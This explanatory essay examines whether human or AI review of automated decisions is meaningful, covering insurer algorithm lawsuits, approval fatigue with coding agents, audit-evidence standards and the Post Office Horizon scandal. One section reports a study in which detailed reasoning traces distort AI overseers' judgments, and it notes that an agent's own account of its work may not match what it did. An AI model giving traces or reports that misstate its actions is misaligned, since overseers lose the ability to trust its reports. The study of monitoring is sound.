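The plaintiffs said their plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna argued that PxDx kept this promise because doctors used it. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected that reading in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). It held that letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button" conflicted with the plan's plain language. It also found that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a request could not even oversee the algorithm. The plaintiffs had therefore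 adequately alleged a breach of California's rule that only a clinician may refuse care as medically unnecessary.

Six people had sued, and their claims fared differently:

- **Unpaid benefits:** The court dismissed this claim for all six, because none had identified a plan term that entitled them to payment.
- **Breach of Cigna's duties under ERISA:** Samantha Dababneh, Randall Rentsch and Abdulhussein Abbas may continue.
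- **California's unfair competition law:** Dababneh and Abbas may continue.

The other three could not challenge PxDx. A Cigna medical officer stated that every PxDx refusal produces a separate letter and that no such letters existed for their claims, and the three offered no evidence to the contrary.

The surviving claims are about how Cigna made its decisions. The plaintiffs could therefore win an order changing the process without proving that Cigna owed anyone money for a particular test.

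By August 2026, Dababneh and Rentsch were the only named plaintiffs, and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the two sides proposed giving the plaintiffs until 29 October to ask for permission to represent everyone similarly affected. Written arguments on that request would continue until March 2027. The existing schedule put the trial in November 2027.

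### Authority at UnitedHealth

A reviewer may have the file, enough time and a way to override the AI, and still have reason to think that using it would hurt their career. A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, and its subsidiary naviHealth raises this possibility. It concerns nH Predict, an AI program that naviHealth uses in connection with care in skilled nursing facilities, where patients often go to recover after a hospital stay.

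The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used nH Predict to refuse care and required employees to follow its output, although the company's policy documents said that clinical staff and physicians would decide. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions and calls this a "faulty premise". Claims for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith are going ahead, but the court has not decided who is right.

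In March 2026 a magistrate judge ruled on which internal records the company must give the plaintiffs. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) covers more than the refusals themselves:

| Subject | UnitedHealth must disclose | It need not disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Records on the performance evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations on care after a hospital stay, from November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees |
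| Governance | The internal AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict, and the names of its members | Internal investigations of other algorithms and AI tools |
| The program | Documents on its design, goals and use, and the names of its developers | Its data, rules and source code, and the medical guidelines behind it |
| Money | Savings it expected on post-hospital care when it bought naviHealth | The companies' overall value, revenue and profits |

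UnitedHealth must also name the staff who took part in decisions to end coverage for 300 patients, and everyone who trained medical directors and care coordinators to use the program. The judge reasoned that the period before nH Predict is relevant because a change in incentives, discipline or refusal rates could be circumstantial evidence of what the program did. A 2024 Senate investigation, cited in the order, found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The timing suggests the program may have contributed to the increase, but the company could have changed its policies or staff at the same time.

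Pay and performance records can help show whether a reviewer has real authority. A job description may allow a reviewer to disagree while a performance target makes disagreement almost impossible. Suppose Menon's insurer expects him to override no more than 1% of refusals, but 2% of the software's refusals are wrong. In 10,000 refusals, 200 would be wrong. Even if he identified all of them, he would have to approve 100 to meet his target.

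Speed targets can have a similar effect. ProPublica found that Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases. Cigna says its medical directors have no incentive to refuse claims. But when a reviewer can sign a refusal in a second and needs several minutes to question one, measuring speed favours signing, even if nobody intended it to.

### Why overriding costs more than accepting

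Overriding an AI also burdens the reviewer more than accepting its output. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026), an article in *The BMJ*, describes an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees what looks like a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. If the doctor accepts the warning, the patient may have an unnecessary and possibly harmful procedure. To override it, the doctor has to reassure the patient, document the disagreement and justify not doing a biopsy. If the doctor overrides the warning and the AI is right, the patient suffers from a late diagnosis and the doctor may be liable for the delay.

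This imbalance can change a decision even when the doctor is fairly confident. Let *q* be the chance, in the doctor's opinion, that the AI is wrong. Let *E* be the effort of explaining an override, *O* the personal cost of overriding a right output, and *A* the personal cost of accepting a wrong one. Accepting costs the doctor *q* × *A* on average, and overriding costs *E* + (1 − *q*) × *O*. A doctor who considered only these costs would override when

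*q* > (*E* + *O*) ÷ (*A* + *O*).

Suppose a doctor faces a penalty of 1 unit for having to explain an override, and 10 for either accepting a wrong output or overriding a correct one. The doctor would override when at least 55% sure that the AI was wrong. If the penalty for accepting a wrong output is only 2, because the doctor can say "the software recommended it", that threshold rises to about 92%. A doctor who was 80% sure that the nodule was harmless would then order the biopsy. Most doctors also care about the patient, so this example exaggerates the effect, but the excuse still pushes them toward accepting the AI's output.

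Menon's costs are just as uneven. If he covers Adler's scan, he has to type a reason, and the insurer pays a bill that his manager can see. If he wrongly refuses it, he will probably hear nothing, since few patients appeal and a different doctor may handle any appeal. So *A* is small for him, although the harm to Adler is large.

Having to give a reason may stop some careless overrides, so overriding need not be effortless. But the effort and risk become a problem when they reflect the employer's convenience more than the likely harm to the patient. An employer can narrow the gap in effort and risk between overriding and approving by protecting reviewers who disagree in good faith and by asking for a short reason for approvals too. Asking for reasons for approvals adds work, and reviewers in a hurry may paste the same sentence into every case.

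### Approval fatigue with software agents

Companies that use coding agents also face the problem of volume. An agent may ask many times in one task for permission to run a command, edit a file or install a program. Suppose an engineer receives 120 requests in a day. Spending 15 seconds on each would take half an hour, but spending five minutes on each would take ten hours, longer than the working day.

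Researchers use the term "approval fatigue" for the inattention that constant prompts produce. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on shortcuts that some experienced developers take, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passes automated tests. These shortcuts often work, which is why people keep using them, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests miss the fault.

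A high approval rate does not show whether this has happened. Suppose two engineers each receive 1,000 requests, of which 20 would do damage, and each approves 95%:

| | Harmful requests rejected | Harmless requests rejected | Approval rate | Harmful requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive engineer | 18 | 32 | 95% | 2 |
| Inattentive engineer | 1 | 49 | 95% | 19 |

A perfect reviewer would approve even more, 98%, because most of the requests are harmless. The approval rate therefore depends heavily on what the agent asks about. If the company let the agent carry out 900 of the harmless actions without asking, the engineers would see 100 requests, 20 of them harmful. A perfect reviewer would then approve 80%, and each request would be ten times as likely to be harmful.

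Careless approvals may also affect later versions of the agent. Developers often train AI models on people's responses, and Mitchell and colleagues warn of a feedback loop in which training reinforces poor oversight. If an engineer approves a risky deletion without reading the request, training on that approval may teach the model that such deletions are acceptable.

They suggest that developers add pauses at important points, and that employers rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue, and keep up their skills in the underlying work. These measures seem sensible, but rotation alone would not help if every engineer on the rota received ten hours of requests a day.

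### Whether real review uses up the time saved

Relins and Birks argue that an organisation using general-purpose AI cannot have both the full savings of automation and meaningful review. When an AI system summarises evidence or writes an assessment, it does the analyst's own work. To find an error, a reviewer must either know the right analysis already, and so have little need for the system, or work it out independently, which repeats the work the system was supposed to save.

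They accept that human review can work for tools built for a single task. For example, a tool that estimates the chance that two photographs show the same person has a measurable error rate, and an officer can weigh its score against other facts without repeating the calculation. But they recommend pausing operational use of general-purpose AI in policing until researchers develop adequate ways to test it there.

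Their argument is too strong for outputs that are easier to check than to produce. Suppose the insurer's software had reported that Adler completed six weeks of physiotherapy and cited the letter on page 31. Menon could confirm this in under a minute, without reading the rest of the file. But the software reported that the file contained no record of physiotherapy, and he has to look through all forty pages to check that. Confirming that something is missing is generally harder than confirming that it is present, and refusals often rest on missing evidence.

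Summaries have the same weakness. Relins and Birks point out that a text can mislead by leaving out evidence even if every sentence in it is true. A supervisor may decide not to escalate a concern about a vulnerable person because an AI summary of an incident report left out evidence, and checking each statement in the summary would not reveal the omission. Software can reduce the work of checking somewhat. If it had listed the pages it could not read, Menon could have started with page 31, though he would still have depended on the software to detect which pages it had failed to read.

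Organisations can also save time by reviewing fewer decisions. Suppose a doctor would need 20 minutes to review each of 10,000 requests, or about 3,333 hours in total. If software approved 8,000 of them and doctors read the other 2,000 in full, the work would take about 667 hours, or 80% less. Doctors could still review every refusal carefully. But all the time saved comes from requests that no doctor reads, so Relins and Birks are right that an organisation saves time only where it relaxes oversight.

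In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage, which it had been paying for without review, to the PxDx list. It estimated that the change would lead to about 17,800 refusals a year and save $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. Former executives told ProPublica that refusing a claim in the ordinary way, with a nurse and then a doctor reading it, could cost a few hundred dollars. At $300 each, refusing those claims would have cost about $5.3 million, more than twice the saving, so it would have been cheaper for Cigna to keep paying for the tests.

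A five-minute review of each claim would have left most of the $2.4 million saving intact. If a doctor's time costs $200 an hour, those reviews would cost about $300,000 a year, or one-eighth of the saving. That excludes the cost of obtaining patients' records, which could be considerable. Cigna added the nerve test to the list.

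## What makes automatically produced evidence reliable

Cigna and ProPublica disagree about whether doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each refusal. To settle this, someone would need to find out when the software started and stopped timing, which claims the average covered, and who compiled the figures. An auditor has to ask similar questions about any automated evidence, including a log that makes the reviewers look diligent.

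### What each kind of evidence can show

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a doctor at Ruth Adler's insurer signed every refusal in June before the letter went out. The insurer could offer six kinds of automated evidence:

| Kind | Example | What it can show | What it cannot show by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| System log | Dr Menon's account approved a refusal at 10:42 | An account took an action at a recorded time | Who was at the keyboard, what they read, or whether the log is complete |
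| Configuration snapshot | At midnight, the setting "physician approval required" was on | How the system was set at one moment | How it was set between snapshots |
| Test result | The system held 50 invented refusals until a doctor approved them | The tested version handled those cases correctly | How it handles other cases, or how a later version behaves |
| Model score | The system had 99% confidence in a refusal | How the model rated the case | That the refusal was right, unless someone has compared past scores with outcomes |
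| AI-written summary | "Physicians reviewed all June refusals" | Where to start looking | That the statement is true, or that nothing important is missing |
| One model's verdict on another's work | A second model marks a refusal "compliant" | Whether the refusal fits the material the second model received | Whether that material was complete or genuine |

Logs are usually the strongest automated evidence, because software writes each entry when the event happens and nobody has to write an account afterwards. Snapshots of settings are easier to misread. If an engineer turned the approval step off at 9 a.m. and back on at 6 p.m., a snapshot taken every midnight would always show it on. A log of settings changes would show both changes.

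Test results are harder to interpret for AI than for ordinary software because the same test can give different results on different days. Badagi and colleagues regard a single passing run as weak evidence and consistently high scores over several weeks as strong evidence. Suppose the insurer's software misreads a certain form one time in five. It would pass a single test on that form 80% of the time, but would pass all of ten independent tests only about 11% of the time.

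A system can also reach the right answer for the wrong reason. The software might correctly recommend refusing a scan after reading another patient's notes, and a test of only the recommendation would count this as a success. The insurer can learn even less from public benchmark scores. Badagi and colleagues point out that the top-ranked coding model may still break a bank's own formatting rules, so a benchmark can help a company choose a model but cannot show that the model works on the company's cases.

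### What auditing standards require

Auditors of company accounts have long had to decide when to trust a client's records. Most of the reasoning in their standards also applies to doctors' reviews of scan requests, though the standards were not written for that purpose. The main American standard is *AS 1105*, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States. It requires evidence to be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality, meaning relevant and reliable. More evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality, so a million entries from a faulty log are no more reliable than a thousand.

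Under the standard, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it, and evidence that auditors obtain directly is generally more reliable than evidence they get through someone else. Original documents are also generally more reliable than photocopies, faxes or digitised versions, whose reliability depends on the company's controls over the conversion. Adler's physiotherapy letter reached the insurer by fax, and the insurer had no control that would catch pages its software could not read.

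When a company produced the information itself, the auditor must test whether it is accurate and complete, or test the controls meant to ensure that. The auditor must also check that the information is precise and detailed enough for the purpose.

The board amended the standard in 2024 to deal with technology-assisted analysis, in which auditors use software to examine electronic records. PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) explains that its inspectors had found auditors who did not properly evaluate the data companies gave them. The board's investor advisers also worried that auditors relied too much on such data. The changes apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 and do not specifically address AI.

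One new paragraph covers electronic information that a company received from outside and passed to the auditor. The auditor must find out where the information came from and how the company received, stored and processed it. The auditor must then test whether the company changed it, or test the controls over its handling.

Most other countries use or adapt the international standard, ISA 500. The version now in force requires auditors to "consider the relevance and reliability" of information (quoted in the accounting firm KPMG's comment on an earlier attempt to revise the standard; KPMG, 2023). In August 2026 the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board published a new draft, which it describes as based on principles rather than on particular technologies (IAASB, 2026).

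*IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a summary by Australia's standard-setter, the AUASB, describes draft standards that would require auditors to "evaluate" the relevance and reliability of information instead of merely considering them. The draft lists accuracy, completeness, authenticity, absence of bias and credibility as attributes of reliable information. Auditors would judge which of these matter in a particular case, but they would have to obtain evidence of reliability, either by testing controls or in some other way. Information would count as audit evidence only after an auditor had applied audit procedures to it, so a file taken straight from the client's system would not yet qualify.

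The draft is open for comment until 15 December 2026. IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) sets a target of late 2027 for the final text, which would take effect at least 18 months after approval, or around mid-2029.

Guidance on auditors' own use of AI is arriving sooner. According to ACCA's *FRC guidance on AI tools in audit engagements*, the UK's Financial Reporting Council has published the first guidance from any audit regulator on generative and agentic AI in audits. The IAASB aims to approve four guides on AI-enabled audit tools by June 2027 (*Latest On Our Projects*, 2026).

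### A log extract with a missing day

The two standards suggest six tests for automated evidence, and an invented example shows why an auditor needs all of them. The insurer sends the auditor a log extract listing 8,400 refusals in June. Every row has a doctor's user name and a time before the refusal letter went out, so the control appears to have worked in every case.

In fact the insurer sent 8,800 refusal letters that month, and the sign-off rate was 95.5%. On 17 June an engineer turned off the approval step to clear a backlog, and 400 letters went out without a signature. The person who prepared the extract took it from the table of approvals, which had no rows for unapproved refusals, so the whole day was missing from the file and no error message appeared.

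| Test | The auditor's question | Answer for this extract |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Does it bear on whether a doctor signed every refusal? | Only partly, because it lists approvals rather than refusals |
| Completeness | Does it include every case? | No, 400 are missing |
| Accuracy | Are the entries correct? | Yes, all 8,400 |
| Known origin | Which system did it come from, and who extracted it, and how? | Unknown until the auditor sees the query |
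| Protection from change | Could anyone have altered it since? | Possibly not, but an unaltered copy of an incomplete file is still incomplete |
| Independence | Did it come from someone other than the people under examination? | No, the department that runs the approvals prepared it |

The auditor has to compare the file with something outside it, because the rows are all correct and checking them more carefully would not help. Suppose a contractor printed and posted the letters and billed the insurer for 8,800. The contractor has no stake in whether doctors signed them. AS 1105 requires an auditor to resolve a conflict between two sources, and the contractor's daily totals would quickly lead the auditor to 17 June. The conflict could have had an innocent explanation, for example if the contractor had printed 400 letters twice.

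The direction of the comparison also affects which errors an auditor can find. Under AS 1105, the relevance of evidence depends partly on whether a test is designed to detect overstatement or understatement. An auditor who starts from the approvals and looks for matching letters can find approvals without letters, but must start from the letters to find any that lack approvals.

PCAOB's *Examples of Evaluating the Reliability of External Information* (2025), written by the board's staff, includes a worked example with a similar file. A company receives a daily feed of customer payments from its bank, converts it for its own system and gives the result to its auditor. Because the company processed the data, the auditor must either compare some of the payments with the bank statements or test the company's controls over the feed. Comparing the listed payments with the statements would expose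 an invented payment, which is the main concern when an auditor is testing whether sales happened, but it would not expose a missing one. The insurer's auditor is mainly concerned about missing entries, and so has to start from the source records and check that they appear in the file.

Without an outside count, the auditor could look for gaps in the case numbers or for a weekday with no entries. But an empty day could mean either that there were no refusals or that the software failed to record them. The insurer could remove this doubt by having its software record the number of refusals at the end of each day, even when it is zero.

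### The case for automation

A person collecting evidence by hand can also leave out records from a bad day, and has more opportunity to do it on purpose. For example, if the insurer chooses which 30 screenshots to send, it can choose 30 good ones, and an auditor who sees only those can't know what the other screens look like.

Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* describes one way accountants collect evidence for their SOC 2 reports, which assess whether a service company's controls over customer data are well designed and, in a Type II report, whether they worked over a period. Instead of asking the client for dozens of screenshots or spreadsheets, an accountant can connect a tool to the client's systems and extract the evidence automatically. This leaves the client less room to pick favourable examples, and fits the rule in AS 1105 that evidence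 obtained directly is more reliable. Somebody still decides which systems the tool connects to, and a tool connected only to the insurer's table of approvals would miss 17 June every time.

Software can also examine every case, while a person would have to check a sample. It could match all 8,800 letters with approvals and find the 400 unsigned ones, while an auditor who checked 25 letters at random would have about a 31% chance of missing them all. AS 1105 accepts examining every item when an auditor can automate the procedure effectively.

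Alkan (2026), a business journalist, reports that EY, a large audit firm, processes more than 1.4 trillion lines of accounting entries a year on its audit platform and handed part of this work to AI agents in April 2026. The head of audit innovation at KPMG, another large audit firm, told Alkan that KPMG is moving towards analysing entire data sets instead of samples.

But examining every row is useful only if the file contains every case. Software that checked all 8,400 rows of the June extract would find no exceptions, and reporting "100% tested, 100% passed" would be more misleading than an honest sample of the letters. When commenters asked the PCAOB whether finding no exceptions in a whole set of records would be enough evidence on its own, the board declined to make a rule. Its example was software that matches a company's invoiced quantities with its shipped quantities. Both figures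 come from the company, so the auditor may still need to examine outside documents, such as customers' orders and payments.

### When one model checks another

AI systems now produce more work than people can check, so some companies have a second model check the first model's work. The second model, or overseer, often receives both the answer and a trace, the first model's own written account of its steps. A confidently worded trace could lead the overseer to approve mistakes.

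In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), Chen, Zheng and colleagues tested this with five language models and 19 compliance tasks. The experiment used requests such as finding the best French restaurant in Nashville that met requirements for budget, food and service. An assistant recommended a restaurant, and the overseer read a set of real customer reviews before accepting or rejecting the recommendation. Half of the recommendations were right. Each of the others broke exactly one requirement, and the reviews the overseer read always included one that showed the violation.

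The researchers kept the recommendation and the reviews the same and changed only the trace. Every overseer judged each recommendation under four conditions: with no trace, with a four-step summary, with a detailed account of how the assistant had checked each requirement, and with a longer version of that account, which added a claim that the assistant had specifically re-examined one requirement. When the recommendation was wrong, this was the requirement the restaurant failed, so the claim was false. In half of the trials, each review was also labeled with the name of the restaurant it described. Running every combination three times produced 4,560 judgments, of which 4,551 were usable.

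| Trace | Wrong recommendations rejected (all trials) | Right recommendations rejected (reviews without labels) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3% | 39% |
| Four-step summary | 99.5% | 50% |
| Detailed account | 100% | 60% |
| Detailed account with a claim of re-examination | 100% | 60% |

When overseers rejected a wrong recommendation, they correctly named the requirement it broke in 98% of cases. But more detailed traces made them reject right recommendations 50% more often, while the share of wrong recommendations they caught stayed near its maximum.

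Chen and colleagues explain the result with signal detection theory, which separates the ability to tell right from wrong from the readiness to reject. If *H* is the share of wrong outputs rejected and *F* the share of right outputs rejected, the usual definitions are

sensitivity *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and criterion *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve. A more negative *c* means a greater readiness to reject. Without labels, *d′* was 2.42 with no trace and 2.68 with the most elaborate one, while *c* moved from −0.94 to −1.58. The overseers could tell good work from bad about as well as before, but had become much more suspicious. Their accuracy fell from 80% to 70%.

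The effect varied greatly between models. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B rejected 58% of the correct recommendations when it saw no trace and 96% when it saw the most elaborate one. For two Claude models from Anthropic, the rate rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, increases small enough to be due to chance. Qwen's confidence was also no guide to its reliability, averaging 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

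Labeling the reviews reduced false alarms. Without labels, overseers explained about 60% of their false alarms by saying they could not tell which restaurant a review described. Labels eliminated this reason, and the three susceptible models' false-alarm rates under the most elaborate trace fell by 21 to 32 percentage points. Their rates still rose as the traces became more detailed. Some overseers treated a requirement as broken merely because no review confirmed that the restaurant met it.

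Somebody has to deal with every false alarm. The researchers calculate that, when half of the outputs are wrong, adding a detailed trace is worthwhile only if missing an error is about 15 times as bad as raising a false alarm. Few real systems are wrong that often. At the 2% error rate assumed for Adler's insurer, there are 49 right outputs for every wrong one, so missing an error would have to be about 735 times as bad (15 × 49). Among 10,000 outputs, the trace would help the overseer catch about three more errors, but it would also lead to about 2,060 more false alarms. These figures assume that the rates from the experiment would hold in such a different setting.

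The same caution applies to the near-perfect catch rate, because the experiment covered 19 tasks about restaurants and the overseers always had the evidence that exposed the mistake. It did not test whether they would notice that evidence was missing. For example, an overseer that received the June extract would see 8,400 approvals and no sign of a problem.

### Why a system's own account is weak evidence

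Chen and colleagues call a trace "a narrative of due diligence rather than evidence". The model that did the work also wrote the trace, which need not match what the model did. Similarly, under the auditing standard AS 1105, asking a company's staff is never enough by itself to show that a control worked. An AI agent's report on its own work deserves about as much weight as an employee's answer to an auditor.

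Suppose an agent reports that it backed up a database before deleting 4,000 customer records. If it misunderstood the command, its report will probably repeat the mistake. A storage service log that the agent cannot write to would be better evidence, because it would show whether and when a file arrived and how large it was. But the file could still be damaged or come from the wrong database. An engineer could check for both problems by restoring the backup on a spare machine and looking for the 4,000 records.

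An independent record can have its own faults, as the missing day shows, but a mistake by the agent does not automatically produce a matching mistake in the record. A second model does not guarantee this independence, because both models may have received the same faulty text.

A trace can still help a reviewer find the pages to check. Chen and colleagues recommend removing or shortening the trace before a susceptible overseer sees it, or having one model check the trace and another judge the answer.

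Summaries can mislead by leaving out evidence or by separating it from what it describes. Chen and colleagues give the example of a compliance dashboard that collects the text of every complaint about price in one panel but leaves out the restaurants' names. Chen and colleagues' own unlabelled reviews had the same defect, which accounted for most of the false alarms even though the text of the reviews was complete.

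Averages can hide just as much. Suppose the insurer's monthly report gives an average review time of four minutes. Doctors could have spent about four minutes on every case, or ten seconds on 90% of the cases and 38.5 minutes on the rest. This is why AS 1105 treats the level of detail as part of whether evidence is relevant. To find out whether doctors rushed, an auditor needs the time for each case.

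### Where a person still has to check

People don't need to check every result when the rule is exact, the records are complete, and someone has tested the software on cases with known answers. Examples include matching letters with approvals, adding totals, and finding gaps in case numbers. Software does these tasks faster than people and makes fewer mistakes. A person should still check the query before its first use and again whenever someone changes it or the system behind it.

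The effort spent checking evidence should also depend on the risk. The PCAOB's staff give the example of a company that pays many small invoices from unrelated suppliers and stores them exactly as they arrive. If there is no more than a remote chance that someone has altered the invoices in a way that matters, the staff accept that the auditor need not test separately for changes.

A human check becomes necessary when the evidence needs interpretation, or when the missing material could change the answer:

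| Use of automated evidence | What a person should check |
|---|---|
| Matching every refusal letter with an approval | The query, the total number of letters, and every mismatch |
| Letting cases with a high confidence score skip review | A random sample of those cases, against the original documents |
| Using an AI summary to find the right part of a file | Nothing extra, if the reviewer reads that part and does not assume the rest is irrelevant |
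| Refusing treatment on the basis of an AI summary | The original documents, in every case |
| Having a second model look for errors | Everything it rejects, and a sample of what it accepts |
| Using a second model's approval as proof that a control worked | The underlying records, and whether they are complete |

Marc Welters, who chairs the Dutch professional body for IT auditors, told Alkan that auditors now have to ask whether the whole process has adequate controls and human oversight, as well as whether an individual output is reliable. Software can list the mismatches, for example, but it cannot determine what they mean. The PCAOB's amendments require auditors to determine whether the items they investigate point to an error in the accounts or a weakness in a control, and allow them to deal with related items together when appropriate.

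Software could match 8,400 of the June refusal letters to a doctor's approval without anyone reading them. A person would have to decide to start the check from the letters, then find out why the other 400 had no approval and whether any of those patients should have had their treatment.

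## How automated evidence lost trust: the Post Office and Delve cases

The auditor of the June refusals could find the missing day because a printing contractor had kept its own count of the letters. Managers of Post Office branches in Britain had no such outside record when the Post Office accused them of losing or stealing its money. The Post Office based the accusations on figures from Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the computer company Fujitsu and introduced to branches from 1999.

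### How Horizon produced shortfalls

Most of the managers were subpostmasters, self-employed people who ran a branch under contract, often alongside a shop. At the end of each accounting period they counted the cash, and Horizon calculated how much there should have been from the transactions it had recorded. If the count was lower, the difference appeared as a shortfall. A false entry could therefore create a shortfall in a branch where no money was missing.

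This happened in 2015 at Dalmellington in Scotland. The manager recorded an £8,000 cash delivery to a small outreach branch, but the screen did not clear, and further presses of the Enter key recorded the same delivery three more times. Horizon's records then showed £32,000 where there was only £8,000, a shortfall of £24,000. An earlier fault, named after the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk, stopped the terminals in a branch from exchanging data properly, which could also make the branch's accounts wrong.

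The contract made managers liable for losses they had caused through carelessness or error, but the Post Office treated any shortfall as the manager's debt unless the manager could explain it. Horizon had no button for disputing a figure. To close the period and keep trading, a manager had to pay the difference or accept it as a debt, and some signed accounts they believed were wrong. The Post Office could then charge them with false accounting as well as theft. It brought most of these prosecutions itself, without the police or the state prosecutor. In all, UK courts convicted more than 900 people in cases connected with Horizon.

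### The presumption that computers work

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors in English criminal courts who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended abolishing this rule. It thought the rule burdensome, and pointed out that someone who received a printout might have no means of certifying the machine that produced it. It also relied on the view that most computer errors are either immediately obvious or caused by data entry mistakes.

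Parliament's repeal of section 69 took effect in April 2000, while the Post Office was still installing Horizon in its branches. The courts returned to an older presumption that "mechanical instruments were in order at the material time" unless there was evidence to the contrary. A prosecutor could now present Horizon's figures without first proving that Horizon worked. If the defendant produced evidence of a fault, the prosecutor had to show that the figures were reliable.

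The presumption is sensible enough for a clock or a set of scales, which anyone can check against another, but Horizon's faults were harder to notice. A false shortfall looked like a real one, and the manager might learn of it only weeks after the faulty entry.

A system can also be right nearly all the time and still be poor evidence in the cases that reach court, so it was not enough for a court to ask whether Horizon usually worked. As an invented example, suppose 10,000 branches each submit 12 accounts a year, and a software fault creates a large false shortfall in one account in 10,000. That makes 12 false shortfalls a year out of 120,000 accounts. If theft causes a shortfall of the same size in one account in 5,000, there are also 24 real ones. Investigators look only at the 36 accounts with a shortfall, and a third of those managers are innocent, although the software got 99.99% of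 accounts right.

### Why managers could not get the records

To produce evidence of a fault, a manager needed to know what had happened inside the system. Branch reports listed transactions but could not show whether a person or a fault had created them. Fujitsu held the full audit data, but managers could not request it themselves, and the Post Office could make only a limited number of requests under its contract without paying extra.

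Fujitsu also kept a log of known errors and records of the incidents its engineers had investigated. A manager could have used these to check whether the same thing had happened elsewhere. Without them, each manager appeared to be an isolated case, and many recall helpline staff telling them that nobody else had such problems.

Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, called the helpline 91 times about shortfalls in his accounts. The Post Office sued him for about £25,000, and he defended himself in the High Court without a lawyer. In 2007 the judge held that Castleton had to prove the branch accounts wrong because he had signed them. He could not, and the judge concluded that Horizon had been working properly in all material respects. Castleton had to pay the Post Office's costs of about £321,000 and went bankrupt.

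Castleton's case was civil, so the repeal of section 69 did not decide it. His signature on the figures had much the same effect as the presumption. But it was weak evidence that he agreed with them, since a manager who refused to sign could not carry on trading.

Seema Misra, who ran a branch in West Byfleet, had a lawyer and an independent computer expert at her 2010 trial for theft. Her defence repeatedly asked for more of Horizon's data but received only part of it. The jury convicted her, and she was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. Having an expert was not enough, because the expert could examine only the data the prosecution handed over.

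In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer who had testified for the prosecution had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. People who had been convicted learned of this advice only in 2020.

### The 2019 judgment and the public inquiry

A group of 555 claimants, led by former subpostmaster Alan Bates, obtained the error log and incident records by suing the Post Office. Their expert could search these records for faults that had affected several branches, which no defendant had been able to do alone.

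Mr Justice Fraser's December 2019 judgment on Horizon found that bugs had caused discrepancies in branch accounts on many occasions, and that the original version of the system was "not remotely robust". He called the Post Office's insistence on Horizon's reliability "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat". He also found that Fujitsu staff could alter a branch's data remotely without the manager's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied.

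In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It held that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon properly and to disclose what it knew, in cases where Horizon's reliability was essential to the prosecution. In 2024 an Act of Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and Scotland passed its own law.

Fraser's judgment was mainly about the software. The public inquiry under Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, has also examined what people knew about it. In the first volume of its report, published in July 2025, the inquiry found that some senior Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original Horizon could produce false data. The Post Office still maintained that its figures were always accurate. The inquiry also reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

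Most of the convictions have been overturned, but the presumption remains. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice called for evidence on how to change it, and the rule was still in force when the call closed that April. Changing it is difficult for much the same reason as in 1997. Nearly every prosecution now includes computer evidence, and if prosecutors had to prove that every telephone and camera worked, ordinary trials could stall over points that nobody seriously disputes. The ministry therefore proposed separating evidence that software generates, such as an accounting balance, from routine digital material such as text messages and photographs.

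A group of lawyers and computer scientists, including the barrister Paul Marshall, had already suggested a middle course. The party relying on a system would first disclose its known errors, its history of changes, and any audits of it. That party would have to prove more only if those records raised doubts. This would have helped Misra, since her expert could have started from a list of known faults, but it would help much less against a fault nobody had recorded.

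### What a compliance platform does

Horizon was a working accounting system with faults. The allegations against Delve, an American start-up, concern documents that looked like the result of an examination.

Companies that store other firms' data often need a SOC 2 report, issued by an independent certified public accountant (CPA), before a large customer will sign a contract. A compliance platform is software that helps a company prepare, typically by supplying draft policies and a list of controls, collecting evidence from the company's cloud and staff systems, and giving the accountant a place to inspect that evidence. Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* describes the company's service in these terms and adds that Delve gives customers a draft report to edit before licensed auditors test the controls and issue the final version.

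Different people have to write different parts of a SOC 2 report:

| Part | Who is responsible for it |
|---|---|
| The opinion on whether the controls are sound | The auditor |
| A signed statement that the description is accurate | The company's management |
| A description of the company's systems and security | The company |
| The list of controls | The company, often with a platform's help |
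| The tests of each control, and their results | The auditor |

A platform can reasonably standardise the list of controls, because many small software companies need the same ones. But the test results should depend on what the auditor found at each company.

### The allegations against Delve

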